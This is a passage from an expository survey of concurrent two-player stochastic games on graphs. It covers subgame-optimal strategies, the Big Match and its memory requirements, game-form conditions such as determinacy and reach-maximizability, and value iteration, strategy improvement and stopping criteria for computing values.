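Player 1 can instead pick $b$ with probability $\varepsilon_k=2^{-k}$ on the $k$-th visit to *choice*, and $a$ otherwise. If player 2 always picks $d$, the play visits *detour 1* at most once on average, so these visits stop with probability 1. If player 2 picks $f$, player 1 wins with probability 1/2. If player 2 picks $e$ on the $k$-th visit, player 1 wins immediately with probability $\varepsilon_k$, and otherwise the play goes to *detour 2*. From there on, player 1 uses the memoryless strategy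 with $\eta=\varepsilon_k$. The total probability of winning is then at least

$$\varepsilon_k+(1-\varepsilon_k)\cdot\frac{1-\varepsilon_k}{2}=\frac{1+\varepsilon_k^2}{2}>\frac12.$$

The chance of winning immediately pays for the later use of $c$.

With finite memory, the probability of $b$ could not keep shrinking without reaching 0. Player 2 could pick $d$ until player 1 had no chance of picking $b$, and then pick $e$. The play would go to *detour 2* without player 1 having gained anything to make up for $c$. Player 2 could repeat this forever.

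### Strategies that stay optimal after every history

The strategy in this example is optimal at the start of the play, but not at every later point. Once the play has reached *detour 2*, the strategy guarantees only $(1-\varepsilon_k)/2$, although the value there is still 1/2. Bordais and colleagues study subgame-optimal strategies, which guarantee the value of the current state after every history, even one in which the opponent has made mistakes. The example has an optimal strategy but no subgame-optimal one.

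Their results cover all objectives for which the first finitely many rounds do not affect who wins, including Büchi, co-Büchi and parity. For these, a strategy of player 1 is subgame-optimal exactly when it meets two conditions after every history:

1. At the current state $s$, it chooses an optimal distribution for the matrix game $M_s$, whose payoffs are the expected values of the next state.
2. Whatever deterministic strategy player 2 uses, player 1 wins with probability 1 if the play settles among states that share a single positive value.

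The second condition is needed even for states of value 1/4, say. If play settled there and player 1 still had a chance of losing, then by a zero-one law from probability theory, player 1's chance of winning would fall below 1/4 after some later history, and the strategy would not be optimal from that point. A value of 1/4 can only come from the possibility that play moves to other states.

A subgame-optimal strategy exists exactly when some optimal strategy meets the first condition. To construct one, Bordais and colleagues treat each group of states with the same positive value as a separate game, where player 1 may use only distributions that are optimal in $M_s$ and wins by leaving the group. They show that every state in this game has positive value, and that player 1 can therefore win with probability 1 from every state. Combining these winning strategies gives a subgame-optimal strategy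 for the whole game.

Playing subgame-optimally therefore takes no more memory than winning almost surely after every history. In Büchi and co-Büchi games, if a subgame-optimal strategy exists, then a memoryless one does too. The three researchers had already proved this for Büchi games in 2022. In parity games, even almost-sure winning can require infinite memory, as in the version of Skirmish where the play returns from *wet*.

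Infinite memory matters here because it allows infinitely many different probabilities. Bordais and colleagues say that a strategy has finite choice if it uses only finitely many distributions at each state, as every finite-memory strategy does. If a parity game has an optimal strategy with finite choice, it also has a memoryless optimal one. The same holds for objectives that require the long-run average to reach a threshold. A small amount of memory therefore never makes the difference in playing optimally: if no memoryless strategy is optimal, no finite-memory strategy is either. (In some games, a local condition on the simultaneous choices guarantees memoryless optimal strategies from the outset.)

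### The Big Match

The standard example for the limit-average payoff is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. In each round, player 2 picks 0 or 1 and player 1 tries to predict the choice. A correct prediction earns one point. After player 1 predicts 1 for the first time, player 1 receives that round's payoff in every later round.

| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
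| Player 1 predicts 0 | 1 point, play on | 0 points, play on |
| Player 1 predicts 1 | 0 points forever | 1 point forever |

Player 2 can pick 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin in each round, which makes the expected payoff 1/2 in every round whatever player 1 does. In *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, Neyman (2026) gives a short argument that player 2 cannot do better. For any strategy of player 2, let $q_t$ be the probability that player 2 picks 1 in round $t$ if player 1 has predicted 0 in every earlier round. If $q_t$ never exceeds 1/2, player 1 can predict 0 forever. Otherwise, player 1 can predict 0 until the first round in which $q_t$ exceeds 1/2, and predict 1 in that round. In both cases, the expected payoff is at least 1/2 in every round.

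To show that the value is 1/2, we also need a strategy for player 1 that guarantees close to 1/2 whatever player 2 does. This is easy if the game has a known length. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, note that player 1 can then guarantee 1/2 by predicting 1 with probability $1/(k+1)$ when $k$ rounds remain. With discount factor $\lambda$, player 1 can guarantee 1/2 by predicting 1 in every round with probability $(1-\lambda)/(2-\lambda)$, which is 1/101 for $\lambda=0.99$. The limit-average game has no final round from which to calculate the probability, and the probability for the discounted game falls to 0 as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

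Simple strategies guarantee nothing in the limit-average game:

- If a memoryless strategy predicts 1 with positive probability, player 2 always picks 0, and the game freezes at 0 points. If it never predicts 1, player 2 always picks 1.
- If player 1 uses only a clock, player 2 can pick 0 until the probability that player 1 will ever predict 1 later is tiny, and then pick 1 forever.
- If player 1 has finite memory that player 2 can follow, player 2 picks 0 whenever player 1 might predict 1, and picks 1 otherwise. The game can then freeze only at 0 points, and player 1 scores only finitely often before that. Hiding the memory does not help unless player 1 also has a clock.

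### The counting strategy of Blackwell and Ferguson

Blackwell and Ferguson found a strategy in 1968 that comes as close to 1/2 as desired. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) presents it using a counter that starts at a large number $M$, rises by 1 when player 2 picks 0, and falls by 1 when player 2 picks 1. When the counter is at $n$, player 1 predicts 1 with probability $1/(n+1)^2$, which is 1 at $n=0$. Player 1 therefore takes more risk after a run of bad rounds, when player 2 has been picking 1 often.

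To see why this works, give each situation a score. The score is 1 if the game has frozen at one point, 0 if it has frozen at zero points, and $\frac{n}{2(n+1)}$ if it is still going. If player 2 picks 1, the expected score after the round is

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)^2}\cdot1+\frac{n(n+2)}{(n+1)^2}\cdot\frac{n-1}{2n}=\frac{n}{2(n+1)}.$$

If player 2 picks 0, it is

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)^2}\cdot0+\frac{n(n+2)}{(n+1)^2}\cdot\frac{n+1}{2(n+2)}=\frac{n}{2(n+1)}.$$

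So the score stays the same on average whatever player 2 does. If the game never freezes, the counter never falls below 0, so player 2 has picked 1 at most $M$ times more often than 0. Player 1's long-run average is then at least 1/2, more than the score of any unfrozen situation. The strategy therefore guarantees an expected long-run average of at least $\frac{M}{2(M+1)}$. With $M=49$, this bound is 0.49, and player 1 begins by predicting 1 with probability only 1/2,500.

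### The theorem of Mertens and Neyman

Mertens and Neyman extended this idea in 1981 to all finite stochastic games. Their theorem shows that every such game has a limit-average value $v(s)$ at each state $s$, and that

$$v(s)=\lim_{\lambda\to1}v_\lambda(s),$$

where $v_\lambda(s)$ is the value with discount factor $\lambda$. Bewley and Kohlberg had proved in 1976 that this limit exists and that the values of games with $n$ rounds converge to the same number. What remained was to find strategies that work without a horizon. Mertens and Neyman showed that for every $\varepsilon>0$, each player has one strategy that is $\varepsilon$-optimal both in the infinite game and in every sufficiently long finite one.

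In each round of Mertens and Neyman's strategy, the player plays optimally for a discounted game whose discount factor $\lambda$ changes over time. The player keeps a running total that rises when rewards are better than the discounted value and falls when they are worse. A high total moves $\lambda$ closer to 1 and makes the player more patient. Blackwell and Ferguson's counter has the same effect in the Big Match.

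The guarantee depends on how we average the rewards. Neyman studies averages that ignore any finite number of rounds and do not change when the sequence shifts by one round. For example, one can average over the $n$ rounds starting in round $2^n$, and let $n$ grow. If player 1 uses the counting strategy, player 2 can pick 1 inside these windows and 0 outside them. The long stretches of 0s push the counter up, so player 1 almost never predicts 1 inside a window and scores almost nothing there.

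Neyman constructs a single average of this general kind under which every strategy of player 1 has such a weakness. Player 1 can guarantee only 0, while player 2 cannot hold the payoff below 1/2, so the Big Match has no value under that average. This cannot happen in games where both players have memoryless $\varepsilon$-optimal strategies for the ordinary limit average, because those strategies remain $\varepsilon$-optimal for every average of this kind.

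### A clock and a few bits

The number of values the counter in the Big Match can take grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *The Big Match in Small Space* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký, 2016) reduced the memory needed to about $\log\log T$ bits for the first $T$ rounds. Earlier work had shown that a constant number of bits is not enough without a clock. Whether finite memory is enough with a clock remained open until the paper on a clock and a bit of memory proved that one bit suffices.

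Player 1 divides time into epochs. At the start of an epoch with $s$ rounds, player 1 secretly chooses at most one round in which to predict 1, choosing round $j$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{s-j}$. Player 1 checks each round before the chosen one with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^2$, or about $2\varepsilon$, and cancels the plan to predict 1 if player 2 picked 0 in a checked round. The bit records whether the plan still stands. Player 1 does not have to remember the chosen round, because the clock determines the right probability of predicting 1 in each round if the plan still stands.

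Count a freeze at one point as 1, a freeze at zero points as $-(1-\varepsilon)$, and no freeze as 0. If player 2 picks 1 more often than 0 by $\alpha s$ rounds in the epoch, the expected result is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{(1-\alpha)s}-(1-\varepsilon)^s.$$

Player 1 therefore loses at most $(1-\varepsilon)^s$ per epoch on average. Hansen and colleagues let the length of the $i$-th epoch grow like $\log i$, so that the loss is roughly $1/i^{1+\varepsilon}$. These losses have a finite sum, which player 1 can make as small as desired by starting with risk-free one-round epochs. In an epoch that is bad for player 1, with $\alpha\ge\varepsilon$, the positive term is at least about $1/i^{1-\varepsilon^2}$. If bad epochs made up a fixed fraction of the time, these gains would add up to infinity, which is impossible because the total result cannot exceed 1. Bad epochs therefore become rare, and player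 1's average in the others is close to 1/2 or better.

Player 1 has to keep this bit secret, unlike the bit in repeated Skirmish. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, prove that in the Big Match, no finite memory that player 2 can see guarantees more than 0, even with a clock. Player 2 picks 1 only in late rounds where, given the memory's content, player 1 is very unlikely to predict 1. Finite memory with deterministic updates also fails, because player 2 can work out its contents from the play.

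If the amount of memory may grow, the player does not need to hide its contents from the opponent. The same 2025 paper shows that in every stochastic game, each player has a strategy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the value in all sufficiently long games and, with probability close to 1, uses only $O(\log n)$ memory contents in the first $n$ rounds. The strategy also needs no clock. It replaces Mertens and Neyman's running total with an approximation that takes only the values $M,\gamma M,\gamma^2M,\dots$, for some $\gamma$ slightly above 1. In each round, the approximate total moves up or down one step with a small probability, chosen so that its average change matches the change in the exact total. The saving depends on this randomness, because with deterministic updates and no clock, any strategy that guarantees a positive payoff in the Big Match needs a number of memory contents proportional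 to $n$.

Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman also showed in 2021 that a clock and two secret bits suffice in every absorbing game, meaning a game with only one state that the play can leave. Nobody yet knows whether a clock and some finite amount of secret memory suffice in every stochastic game, or whether the $O(\log n)$ bound for visible memory can be improved.

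## Which kinds of simultaneous choice behave as well as taking turns?

In a finite turn-based parity game, with or without chance, both players always have optimal strategies that are deterministic and memoryless. In Skirmish, player 1 has no optimal strategy because of the table at a single state. In a series of papers that began in 2021, Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux worked out which tables cause such problems. They first test a table in very small games where it is the only real choice, then prove that tables that pass remain harmless when combined in larger games. Bordais's doctoral thesis, *Concurrent two-player antagonistic games on graphs* (2023), describes such tables as behaving well individually and therefore collectively.

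### Tables without payoffs

A game form is a table with a row for each action of player 1, a column for each action of player 2, and an outcome in each cell. The outcomes are only names, with no payoffs attached, and the same outcome may appear in several cells. At a state of a concurrent game, the outcomes are the possible next states, or the distributions from which chance draws the next state. MatchBit (left) and Skirmish (right) have these game forms:

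$$\begin{pmatrix}x&y\\y&x\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}x&y\\y&z\end{pmatrix}$$

In MatchBit, $x$ stands for *matched* and $y$ for *play*. In Skirmish, $x$ stands for *hide*, $y$ for *home* and $z$ for *wet*.

A game form is determined if every way of labelling its outcomes as wins or losses for player 1 produces a row of wins or a column of losses. One of the players can then force a win with a single action.

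A turn-based choice is determined. If only player 1 has a choice, the table has a single column. If that column contains a win, the win is a whole row by itself. Otherwise, the whole column consists of losses. The same argument works for player 2.

The MatchBit table is matching pennies, and it is not determined. If $x$ is a win and $y$ a loss, every row and every column contains both a win and a loss, so neither player has a choice that guarantees a win. The Skirmish table is also not determined when only $y$ is a win.

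Some determined tables are not turn-based. Bordais and colleagues give this example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x&y&z\\y&x&z\\z&z&z\end{pmatrix}$$

Either player can force $z$, player 1 by choosing the last row and player 2 by choosing the last column. If neither does, they play matching pennies for $x$ and $y$. If $z$ is a win for player 1, player 1 wins by choosing the last row, and if it is a loss, player 2 wins by choosing the last column.

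No turn-based game, even one with several turns, offers the players the same choices. If one did, deleting every branch that can lead only to $z$ would leave a turn-based game with outcomes $x$ and $y$, in which either player 2 could force $x$ or player 1 could force $y$. In the full game, the same strategy would allow the forced outcome and perhaps $z$, but not the other outcome. This contradicts the table, where every row or column that contains $x$ also contains $y$, and vice versa.

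Another of their determined tables amounts to a vote in which each player vetoes one of three outcomes:

| | Player 2 vetoes $y$ | Player 2 vetoes $z$ | Player 2 vetoes $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 vetoes $y$ | $x$ | $x$ | $z$ |
| Player 1 vetoes $z$ | $x$ | $y$ | $y$ |
| Player 1 vetoes $x$ | $z$ | $y$ | $z$ |

If at least two of the three outcomes are wins for player 1, player 1 can veto the third. Otherwise, player 2 can veto the only win, if there is one.

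Older work in game theory calls determined game forms tight. *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms* (Gurvich and Naumova, 2022) credits Edmonds and Fulkerson with proving in 1970 that a game form is tight exactly when, whatever numerical payoffs are assigned to its outcomes, both players can play the resulting zero-sum game optimally without randomising. *Monotone bargaining is Nash-solvable* (2017) lists several families of tight game forms, including veto voting and games that are tight because a closed curve divides the plane in two. A whole turn-based parity game can also serve as one round of a larger game. The round is then a table whose rows and columns are the players' strategies and whose entries give the highest priority that occurs infinitely often, and this table is determined.

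### From one table to the whole game

If every local interaction in a concurrent game is determined, the game behaves like a turn-based one. Bordais and colleagues prove this for several kinds of objective:

- Without chance, one of the players has a deterministic winning strategy for every Borel objective. In a finite parity game, that strategy can be memoryless.
- With chance, both players have deterministic memoryless optimal strategies in every finite parity game.
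- With chance and any Borel objective that does not depend on the first finitely many rounds, a player whose value is 1 in a finite game has a deterministic strategy that wins with probability 1.

The proof uses the sequential version of the game, in which player 2 sees player 1's action before replying. We have to show that player 2 gains nothing from seeing it. Suppose player 2 has a deterministic strategy in the sequential version. At a given point in the play, let $R$ be the set of outcomes that the strategy's replies to the rows produce. Label the outcomes in $R$ as losses for player 1 and all others as wins. Every row contains an outcome in $R$, so player 1 has no row of wins. Because the table is determined, player 2 then has a column that lies entirely in $R$, and can choose it without seeing player 1's action.

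In the veto table, suppose player 2 would reply to the three rows with $x$, $x$ and $y$. Then $R=\{x,y\}$, and player 2 can veto $z$. The second row now leads to $y$ instead of $x$. This does no harm, because every state that can come next could also have come next in the sequential version, and the objective depends only on the states. So if the original strategy was good against every sequence of actions, the new one is too.

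The argument fails in Skirmish. In its sequential version, player 2's best replies lead only to *hide* and *wet*, so $R$ consists of these two states. Both columns contain *home*, so neither column lies entirely in $R$.

This construction preserves the amount of memory, so results about finite-memory strategies also carry over from turn-based games. Algorithms do too. For determined tables, the sequential version gives both the values of the concurrent game and the states from which player 1 wins surely.

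A single undetermined table is enough to lose the guarantee that one player has a deterministic winning strategy. The outcomes of such a table can be labelled as wins and losses so that no row contains only wins and no column contains only losses. If a game starts with this table, and the wins lead to a play that satisfies the objective while the losses lead to one that violates it, neither player has a deterministic winning strategy. This works for every objective that some plays satisfy and others violate, because the game needs only one play of each kind.

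### A weaker condition for players who randomise

Determinacy is a stronger condition than we need if the players may randomise. The MatchBit table is undetermined, yet player 1 wins MatchBit almost surely by tossing a coin. In *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games*, Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021) therefore ask which tables guarantee that player 1 has an optimal strategy in a reachability game.

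They test a table in games with one undecided state, a target and a losing state. We choose a set $E$ of outcomes that return the play to the undecided state. Every other outcome $o$ ends the game, by leading to the target with probability $\alpha(o)$ and to the losing state otherwise. Let $v$ be the value of the undecided state, which is the least solution of its local equation. The table passes this test if

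- $v=0$, or
- player 1 has an optimal distribution for the local matrix game under which the play may end in this round, whichever action player 2 chooses.

A table is reach-maximizable if it passes for every choice of $E$ and $\alpha$. The second condition rules out distributions that nominally preserve the value but let player 2 prolong the game forever.

To test the Skirmish table, let $x$ return to the undecided state, and set $\alpha(y)=1$ and $\alpha(z)=0$. This gives Skirmish, where $v=1$ and the only optimal distribution for the local matrix game is to hide. If player 2 then waits, the play cannot end in this round, so this one assignment is enough for the table to fail the test.

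The MatchBit table passes every test, as does any table with at most two outcomes. Suppose one outcome replays the round and the other ends the game with a positive chance of reaching the target. If some column contains only replays, player 2 can choose it forever and $v=0$. Otherwise, player 1 can choose uniformly among the rows, and the play ends with probability 1. The value then equals the ending outcome's chance of reaching the target, so every distribution over the rows, including the uniform one, is optimal in the matrix game. The smallest number of outcomes with which a table can fail is therefore three, as in Skirmish. Determined tables also pass, however many outcomes they have.

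Bordais and colleagues prove that player 1 has an optimal strategy from every state of every finite reachability game built from a collection of tables if and only if all the tables are reach-maximizable. In each such game, player 1 then has a single memoryless strategy that is optimal from all states. The "only if" direction is immediate, because if a table is not reach-maximizable, player 1 has no optimal strategy in one of the small games used to test it.

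For the other direction, we work backwards from the target. We keep adding states where player 1 has a locally optimal distribution that may bring the play closer to the target, against every reply that doesn't give player 1 extra value. Suppose no more states can be added while some states of positive value are missing, and let $v$ be the highest value among them. We treat the outcomes that keep the play among the missing states of value $v$ as replays, and all others as endings. Because the values are the least solution of the local equations, the small game at one of these states also has value $v$. Its table passes the test, so player 1 has a locally optimal distribution that may produce an ending against every action of player 2. An ending that cannot lead to a state we have already added is worth less than $v$. If all the possible endings were like this, the average would fall below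 $v$, and the distribution would not be optimal. So the play may move to a state we have already added, which contradicts the assumption that no more states can be added.

### Büchi and co-Büchi games

*Playing (Almost-)Optimally in Concurrent Büchi and co-Büchi Games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2022) extends the method to these two objectives. The condition for optimal play in a Büchi game is the same as for reachability. We replace each state in the set that player 1 wants to keep visiting with a lottery that player 1 wins with probability equal to the state's value. This turns the Büchi game into a reachability game with the same values, where only the tables outside the set still matter.

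Büchi games need a second condition because even coming close to the value can require infinite memory. In the test games for this condition, an outcome either ends the game with a given value or returns the play to the undecided state, perhaps by way of the Büchi set. Let $u>0$ be the value of the undecided state. For every small $\varepsilon>0$, player 1 needs a distribution that does the following against each action of player 2:

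- If the game may end in this round, the average value of the possible endings, weighted by their probabilities, is at least $u-\varepsilon$.
- If it cannot end, the play has a positive chance of visiting the Büchi set.

The average covers only the endings, because a player who uses the same distribution every round keeps returning until the game ends. In ordinary Skirmish, reaching *home* counts as an ending. Running with probability $\varepsilon$ passes the test, since the endings are worth $1-\varepsilon$ on average against a throw and 1 against waiting. In repeated Skirmish, *home* leads back to *hide*, so the only ending is *wet*, which is worth 0. So running with any positive probability fails the test against a throw, and never running fails it against waiting.

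In a co-Büchi game, player 1 can always get close to the value without memory, so we need a condition only for exact optimality. The condition is that, at each state where player 1 wants the play to settle, player 1 has a locally optimal distribution such that, against each action of player 2, either the game may end or the play certainly makes no forbidden visit. The earlier game with two forbidden detours doesn't meet this condition, because player 2 can always force one of them. If we allow *detour 1*, player 1 can guarantee the value of 1/2 by picking $a$ and $b$ with probability 1/2 each in every round.

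The table lists which game forms guarantee memoryless strategies for player 1:

| Objective | Memoryless optimal strategies | Memoryless $\varepsilon$-optimal strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | all game forms | all game forms |
| Reachability | reach-maximizable outside the target | all game forms |
| Büchi | reach-maximizable outside the Büchi set | the weaker Büchi condition outside the set |
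| co-Büchi | the co-Büchi condition inside the set, reach-maximizable outside it | all game forms |

Every table that satisfies the co-Büchi condition is reach-maximizable, and every reach-maximizable table satisfies the weaker Büchi condition. Both inclusions are strict.

### Parity games

In the test games for parity, each outcome either ends the game with a given value or returns play to the undecided state through a state with some priority. Bordais and colleagues call a game form positionally optimizable if both players have memoryless optimal strategies in all these games. If every local interaction in a finite parity game is positionally optimizable, both players have memoryless optimal strategies in the whole game. Determined game forms and game forms with at most two outcomes are positionally optimizable.

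In a test game with value $u>0$, an optimal distribution for player 1 must satisfy one of two conditions against each action of player 2. Either the game may end, and its endings are worth at least $u$ on average, or play is certain to return to the undecided state, and the highest priority that may occur on the way, including that state's own, is even.

For instance, suppose the undecided state in the MatchBit table has priority 2. Equal bits return the play to this state through a state with priority 3, and different bits end the game with value 1/2. Player 1 would lose if the game went on forever, but can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a coin each round, which ends the game with probability 1.

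The proof takes each group of states with the same value separately and sorts its states into layers, one for each priority. A state joins an even layer if player 1 can arrange a favourable ending or a favourable highest priority among the layers that may come next, and an odd layer if player 2 can do the same. The construction then raises the lowest layer by two priorities, recalculates the layers below, and repeats until all states are in the highest even layer. The test games provide the distribution that player 1 needs at each state.

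Not every table has to pass every test. The further a state's priority is below the highest in its group, the more priorities the tests of its table must cover. Each additional priority makes the condition stricter for some tables, so no fixed number of priorities is enough to test all game forms.

### Checking a table

To check whether a table is determined, we can try every labelling. A table with $k$ outcomes has $2^k$ labellings, or eight for Skirmish.

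We cannot check the conditions for randomised play by trying every value for the endings, because there are infinitely many. Bordais and colleagues express reach-maximizability in the first-order theory of the reals, whose formulas combine polynomial equations and inequalities with "for all real numbers" and "there is a real number". The formula for each choice of $E$ is true exactly when, for all values $\alpha$, there is a distribution that passes the test. Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether a given formula of this kind is true, and later algorithms do so in doubly exponential time.

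The Büchi and co-Büchi conditions are decidable too. For parity, Bordais and colleagues show that it is enough to consider tests whose priorities are consecutive integers, each attached to at least one outcome. A table with $k$ outcomes therefore needs only tests with at most $k$ such priorities, even though games built from the table can have any number of priorities.

The work needed to check a table depends on the size of the table, not the size of the game. A designer can check a small table once and use it at any number of states. For reachability, the guarantee also holds however the probabilities behind the outcomes change, because the test uses only the outcomes' names. The designer can know that a memoryless optimal strategy exists without computing the values of the game.

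The guarantee covers every game built from the approved tables, so the conditions can be stricter than a particular game requires. If a snowball that hits player 1 only sent the play back to *hide*, Skirmish would have the same table with $x$ and $z$ both leading to *hide*. Player 1 could then win almost surely by tossing a coin, as in MatchBit, even though the three-outcome table fails the test.

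Bordais and colleagues give a procedure that finds exactly the states of a given reachability game from which player 1 has an optimal strategy. It works backwards from the target, as in the proof for reach-maximizable tables. Player 1 has no optimal strategy from any state of positive value that the procedure misses, and such states are called bad. The procedure then starts again, excluding any of player 1's distributions that may lead to a bad state against a best reply. It stops when it finds no new bad states.

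Suppose player 1 starts by choosing between Skirmish and MatchBit. Both have value 1, but the procedure marks *hide* as bad. The starting state is not bad, because player 1 can choose MatchBit and win with probability 1. This procedure requires the values of the whole game, so it lacks the main advantage of checking each table separately.

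## How are values computed?

In a reachability game, the values are the least solution of the local equations. There is one equation per undecided state, and each may depend on all the others, so most programs approximate the solution instead of solving the equations directly. The simplest method is value iteration, which starts with an estimate of 1 on the target and 0 everywhere else. In each step, it builds the matrix game at every state from the current estimates, solves it by linear programming, and takes its value as the new estimate.

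The table shows the estimates for the game with the loose shutter, where each step replaces $v$ with $(1+v)/(3+v)$, and for Skirmish, where it replaces $v$ with $1/(2-v)$:

| Step | Shutter game (value $\sqrt2-1$) | Error | Skirmish (value 1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.081 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 0.014 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 7/17 | 0.0024 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 12/29 | 0.0004 | 4/5 | 1/5 |

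In the shutter game, each step cuts the error to about a sixth of its previous value. In Skirmish, the estimate after $n$ steps is $n/(n+1)$. The error is therefore $1/(n+1)$, and each further correct digit takes ten times as many steps.

The estimate after $n$ steps is the highest probability with which player 1 can guarantee reaching the target within $n$ rounds, so it tends to the value from below. This also explains why the estimates converge slowly in Skirmish. Player 1 has to run with probability $1/(n+1)$ when $n$ rounds are left, and so can run rarely only when many rounds remain.

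### Strategy improvement

The strategies behind value iteration depend on how many rounds remain. Strategy improvement produces memoryless strategies instead, along with the probability of winning that each one guarantees. The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues for reachability games works as follows:

1. Start with the strategy that chooses uniformly among all actions at every state.
2. Fix this strategy and solve the Markov decision process that remains for player 2. This gives the probability $w(s)$ of winning that the strategy guarantees from each state $s$.
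3. At each state, compute the value of the matrix game built from $w$. If it is greater than $w(s)$, switch to an optimal distribution for that matrix game. Otherwise, keep the old distribution.
4. Go back to step 2.

Keeping the old distribution when there is a tie ensures that every strategy is proper. In the earlier game where player 1 can wait or toss a coin, the uniform strategy already guarantees 1/2. Waiting then ties with tossing, so the rule stops player 1 from switching to waiting.

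The guarantee never falls from one step to the next, and it is always at least as high as the estimate value iteration gives after the same number of steps. It therefore also converges to the value. If a step changes nothing, the strategy is optimal. This must eventually happen in a turn-based game, because there are only finitely many deterministic memoryless strategies.

In a concurrent game, the algorithm may never finish. In Skirmish, it makes player 1 run with probability 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and cannot finish because no optimal strategy exists. In the shutter game, it produces only rational probabilities for a throw to the left, starting with 1/2, 2/5 and 7/17, so it never reaches the irrational optimum. The guarantees in both games equal the numbers in the table above.

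### How many steps it can take

Purgatory, the row of linked copies of Skirmish, is much worse than Skirmish itself. Hansen and colleagues ran strategy improvement on Purgatory with seven states, where every state has value 1:

| Steps | Guarantee at the first state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.134 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.194 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.248 |

After a hundred million steps, double-precision numbers could no longer represent the strategies. Value iteration does no better, since its estimates never exceed the values these strategies guarantee.

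In general, both algorithms can take doubly exponential time. For Purgatory with an even number $N$ of states and $m$ actions, Hansen and colleagues show that fewer than $2^{m^{N/2}}$ steps of value iteration give an estimate of at most $3m^{-N/2}$. With 20 states and two actions, almost $2^{1024}$ steps still leave the estimate below 0.003. Convergence can be slow even with one undecided state if that state has many actions. With ten actions, 36 million steps leave the estimate at least 0.1 too low.

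Strategy improvement is slow on these games because the probabilities in its strategies shrink slowly. After $t$ steps, the patience of its strategy is at most $e\cdot m\cdot t$, so it takes doubly exponentially many steps to reach the patience that these games require.

Patience also gives an upper bound on the number of value iteration steps. Suppose player 1 has an $\varepsilon$-optimal memoryless strategy with patience $\ell$. Unless the play is in a state from which player 2 can keep it away from the target for certain, this strategy reaches the target within the next $N$ rounds with probability at least $\ell^{-N}$. The game is therefore still undecided after $kN\ell^N$ rounds with probability at most $e^{-k}$, and that many steps bring the estimate within $\varepsilon+e^{-k}$ of the value. Since patience $(1/\varepsilon)^{m^{O(N)}}$ is always enough, so is a number of steps of the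 same form.

A program can avoid the problem in Purgatory by running the limit-sure algorithm first, but this fails if a coin toss at *home* decides whether player 1 wins. All the values then drop to 1/2, so the limit-sure algorithm finds nothing and value iteration is as slow as before.

### Knowing when to stop

The bound on the number of steps is far too large to use as a stopping rule. Programs usually stop when the estimates barely change from one step to the next, but this does not bound the error. In Skirmish, the change first drops below one in a million at step 1,000, when the error is still about one in a thousand. In the seven-state Purgatory, the guarantee rose by less than $10^{-9}$ per step on average over the last 90 million steps, and it was still off by three quarters.

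A reliable rule needs upper bounds as well. The obvious idea is to run value iteration a second time, starting from 1 at every state except those of value 0, and to stop when the upper and lower estimates are close. But the upper estimates can get stuck at a larger solution of the local equations. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, illustrate this with a version of Skirmish in which player 1 may slip. If player 1 runs while player 2 waits, player 1 gets home, gets wet or stays put, with probability 1/3 each:

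| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 throws |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hides | $v$ | 1 |
| Player 1 runs | $(1+v)/3$ | 0 |

The value of this game is 1/2, but every number from 1/2 to 1 solves the local equation. If $v$ starts at 1, hiding looks like a sure win, so the estimate stays at 1.

To fix this, Grobelna and colleagues use the fact that player 1 cannot win without eventually leaving *hide*. Player 1 can hide almost all the time and run with a tiny probability. Player 2's best reply to hiding is to wait, so leaving is worth at most $(1+v)/3$. They lower the upper estimate to this number, a step they call deflating.

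| Step | Lower estimate | Upper estimate without deflating | Upper estimate with deflating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 1 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.413 | 1 | 0.519 |
| 4 | 0.445 | 1 | 0.506 |

In a larger game, the play may get stuck in a set of states. The algorithm looks for sets where the players could together keep the play forever and where the current upper estimates overvalue staying. At every state in such a set, player 1 has a locally optimal distribution that player 2 can answer by keeping the play in the set. Under the current estimates, this distribution is better for player 1 than any that has a chance of leaving the set against every reply. Grobelna and colleagues prove that if no such set exists for the limit of the upper estimates, that limit is the value.

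For each state in such a set, the algorithm solves a smaller matrix game containing only the actions that player 2 uses to trap the play and those with which player 1 can break out. The highest value among these games is the best exit, and no state in the set can be worth more. But player 1 may be unable to reach the best exit from some states, so the algorithm removes the states that have it and repeats the procedure on the rest. In one three-state example, it lowers all three estimates from 1 to 0.9, then two of them to 0.7, and then one of those to 0.2.

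With deflating, the upper bounds converge to the values, so the algorithm stops for every tolerance. It can still take doubly exponential time, because better upper bounds do not make the lower bounds converge faster.

An earlier attempt, *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (Eisentraut, Křetínský and Rotar, 2019), defined leaving in terms of single actions instead of distributions. According to Grobelna and colleagues, its upper estimates may fail to converge when the play can get stuck.

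### Bounds from both players' strategies

We can also get an upper bound on the value by fixing any memoryless strategy of player 2 and computing the best that player 1 can achieve against it. In the shutter game, player 1 guarantees a win with probability 7/17 by throwing left with probability 5/12. If player 2 stands left with probability 5/12, player 1 wins with probability at most 5/12. The value therefore lies between 0.411 and 0.417, regardless of how we found the two strategies.

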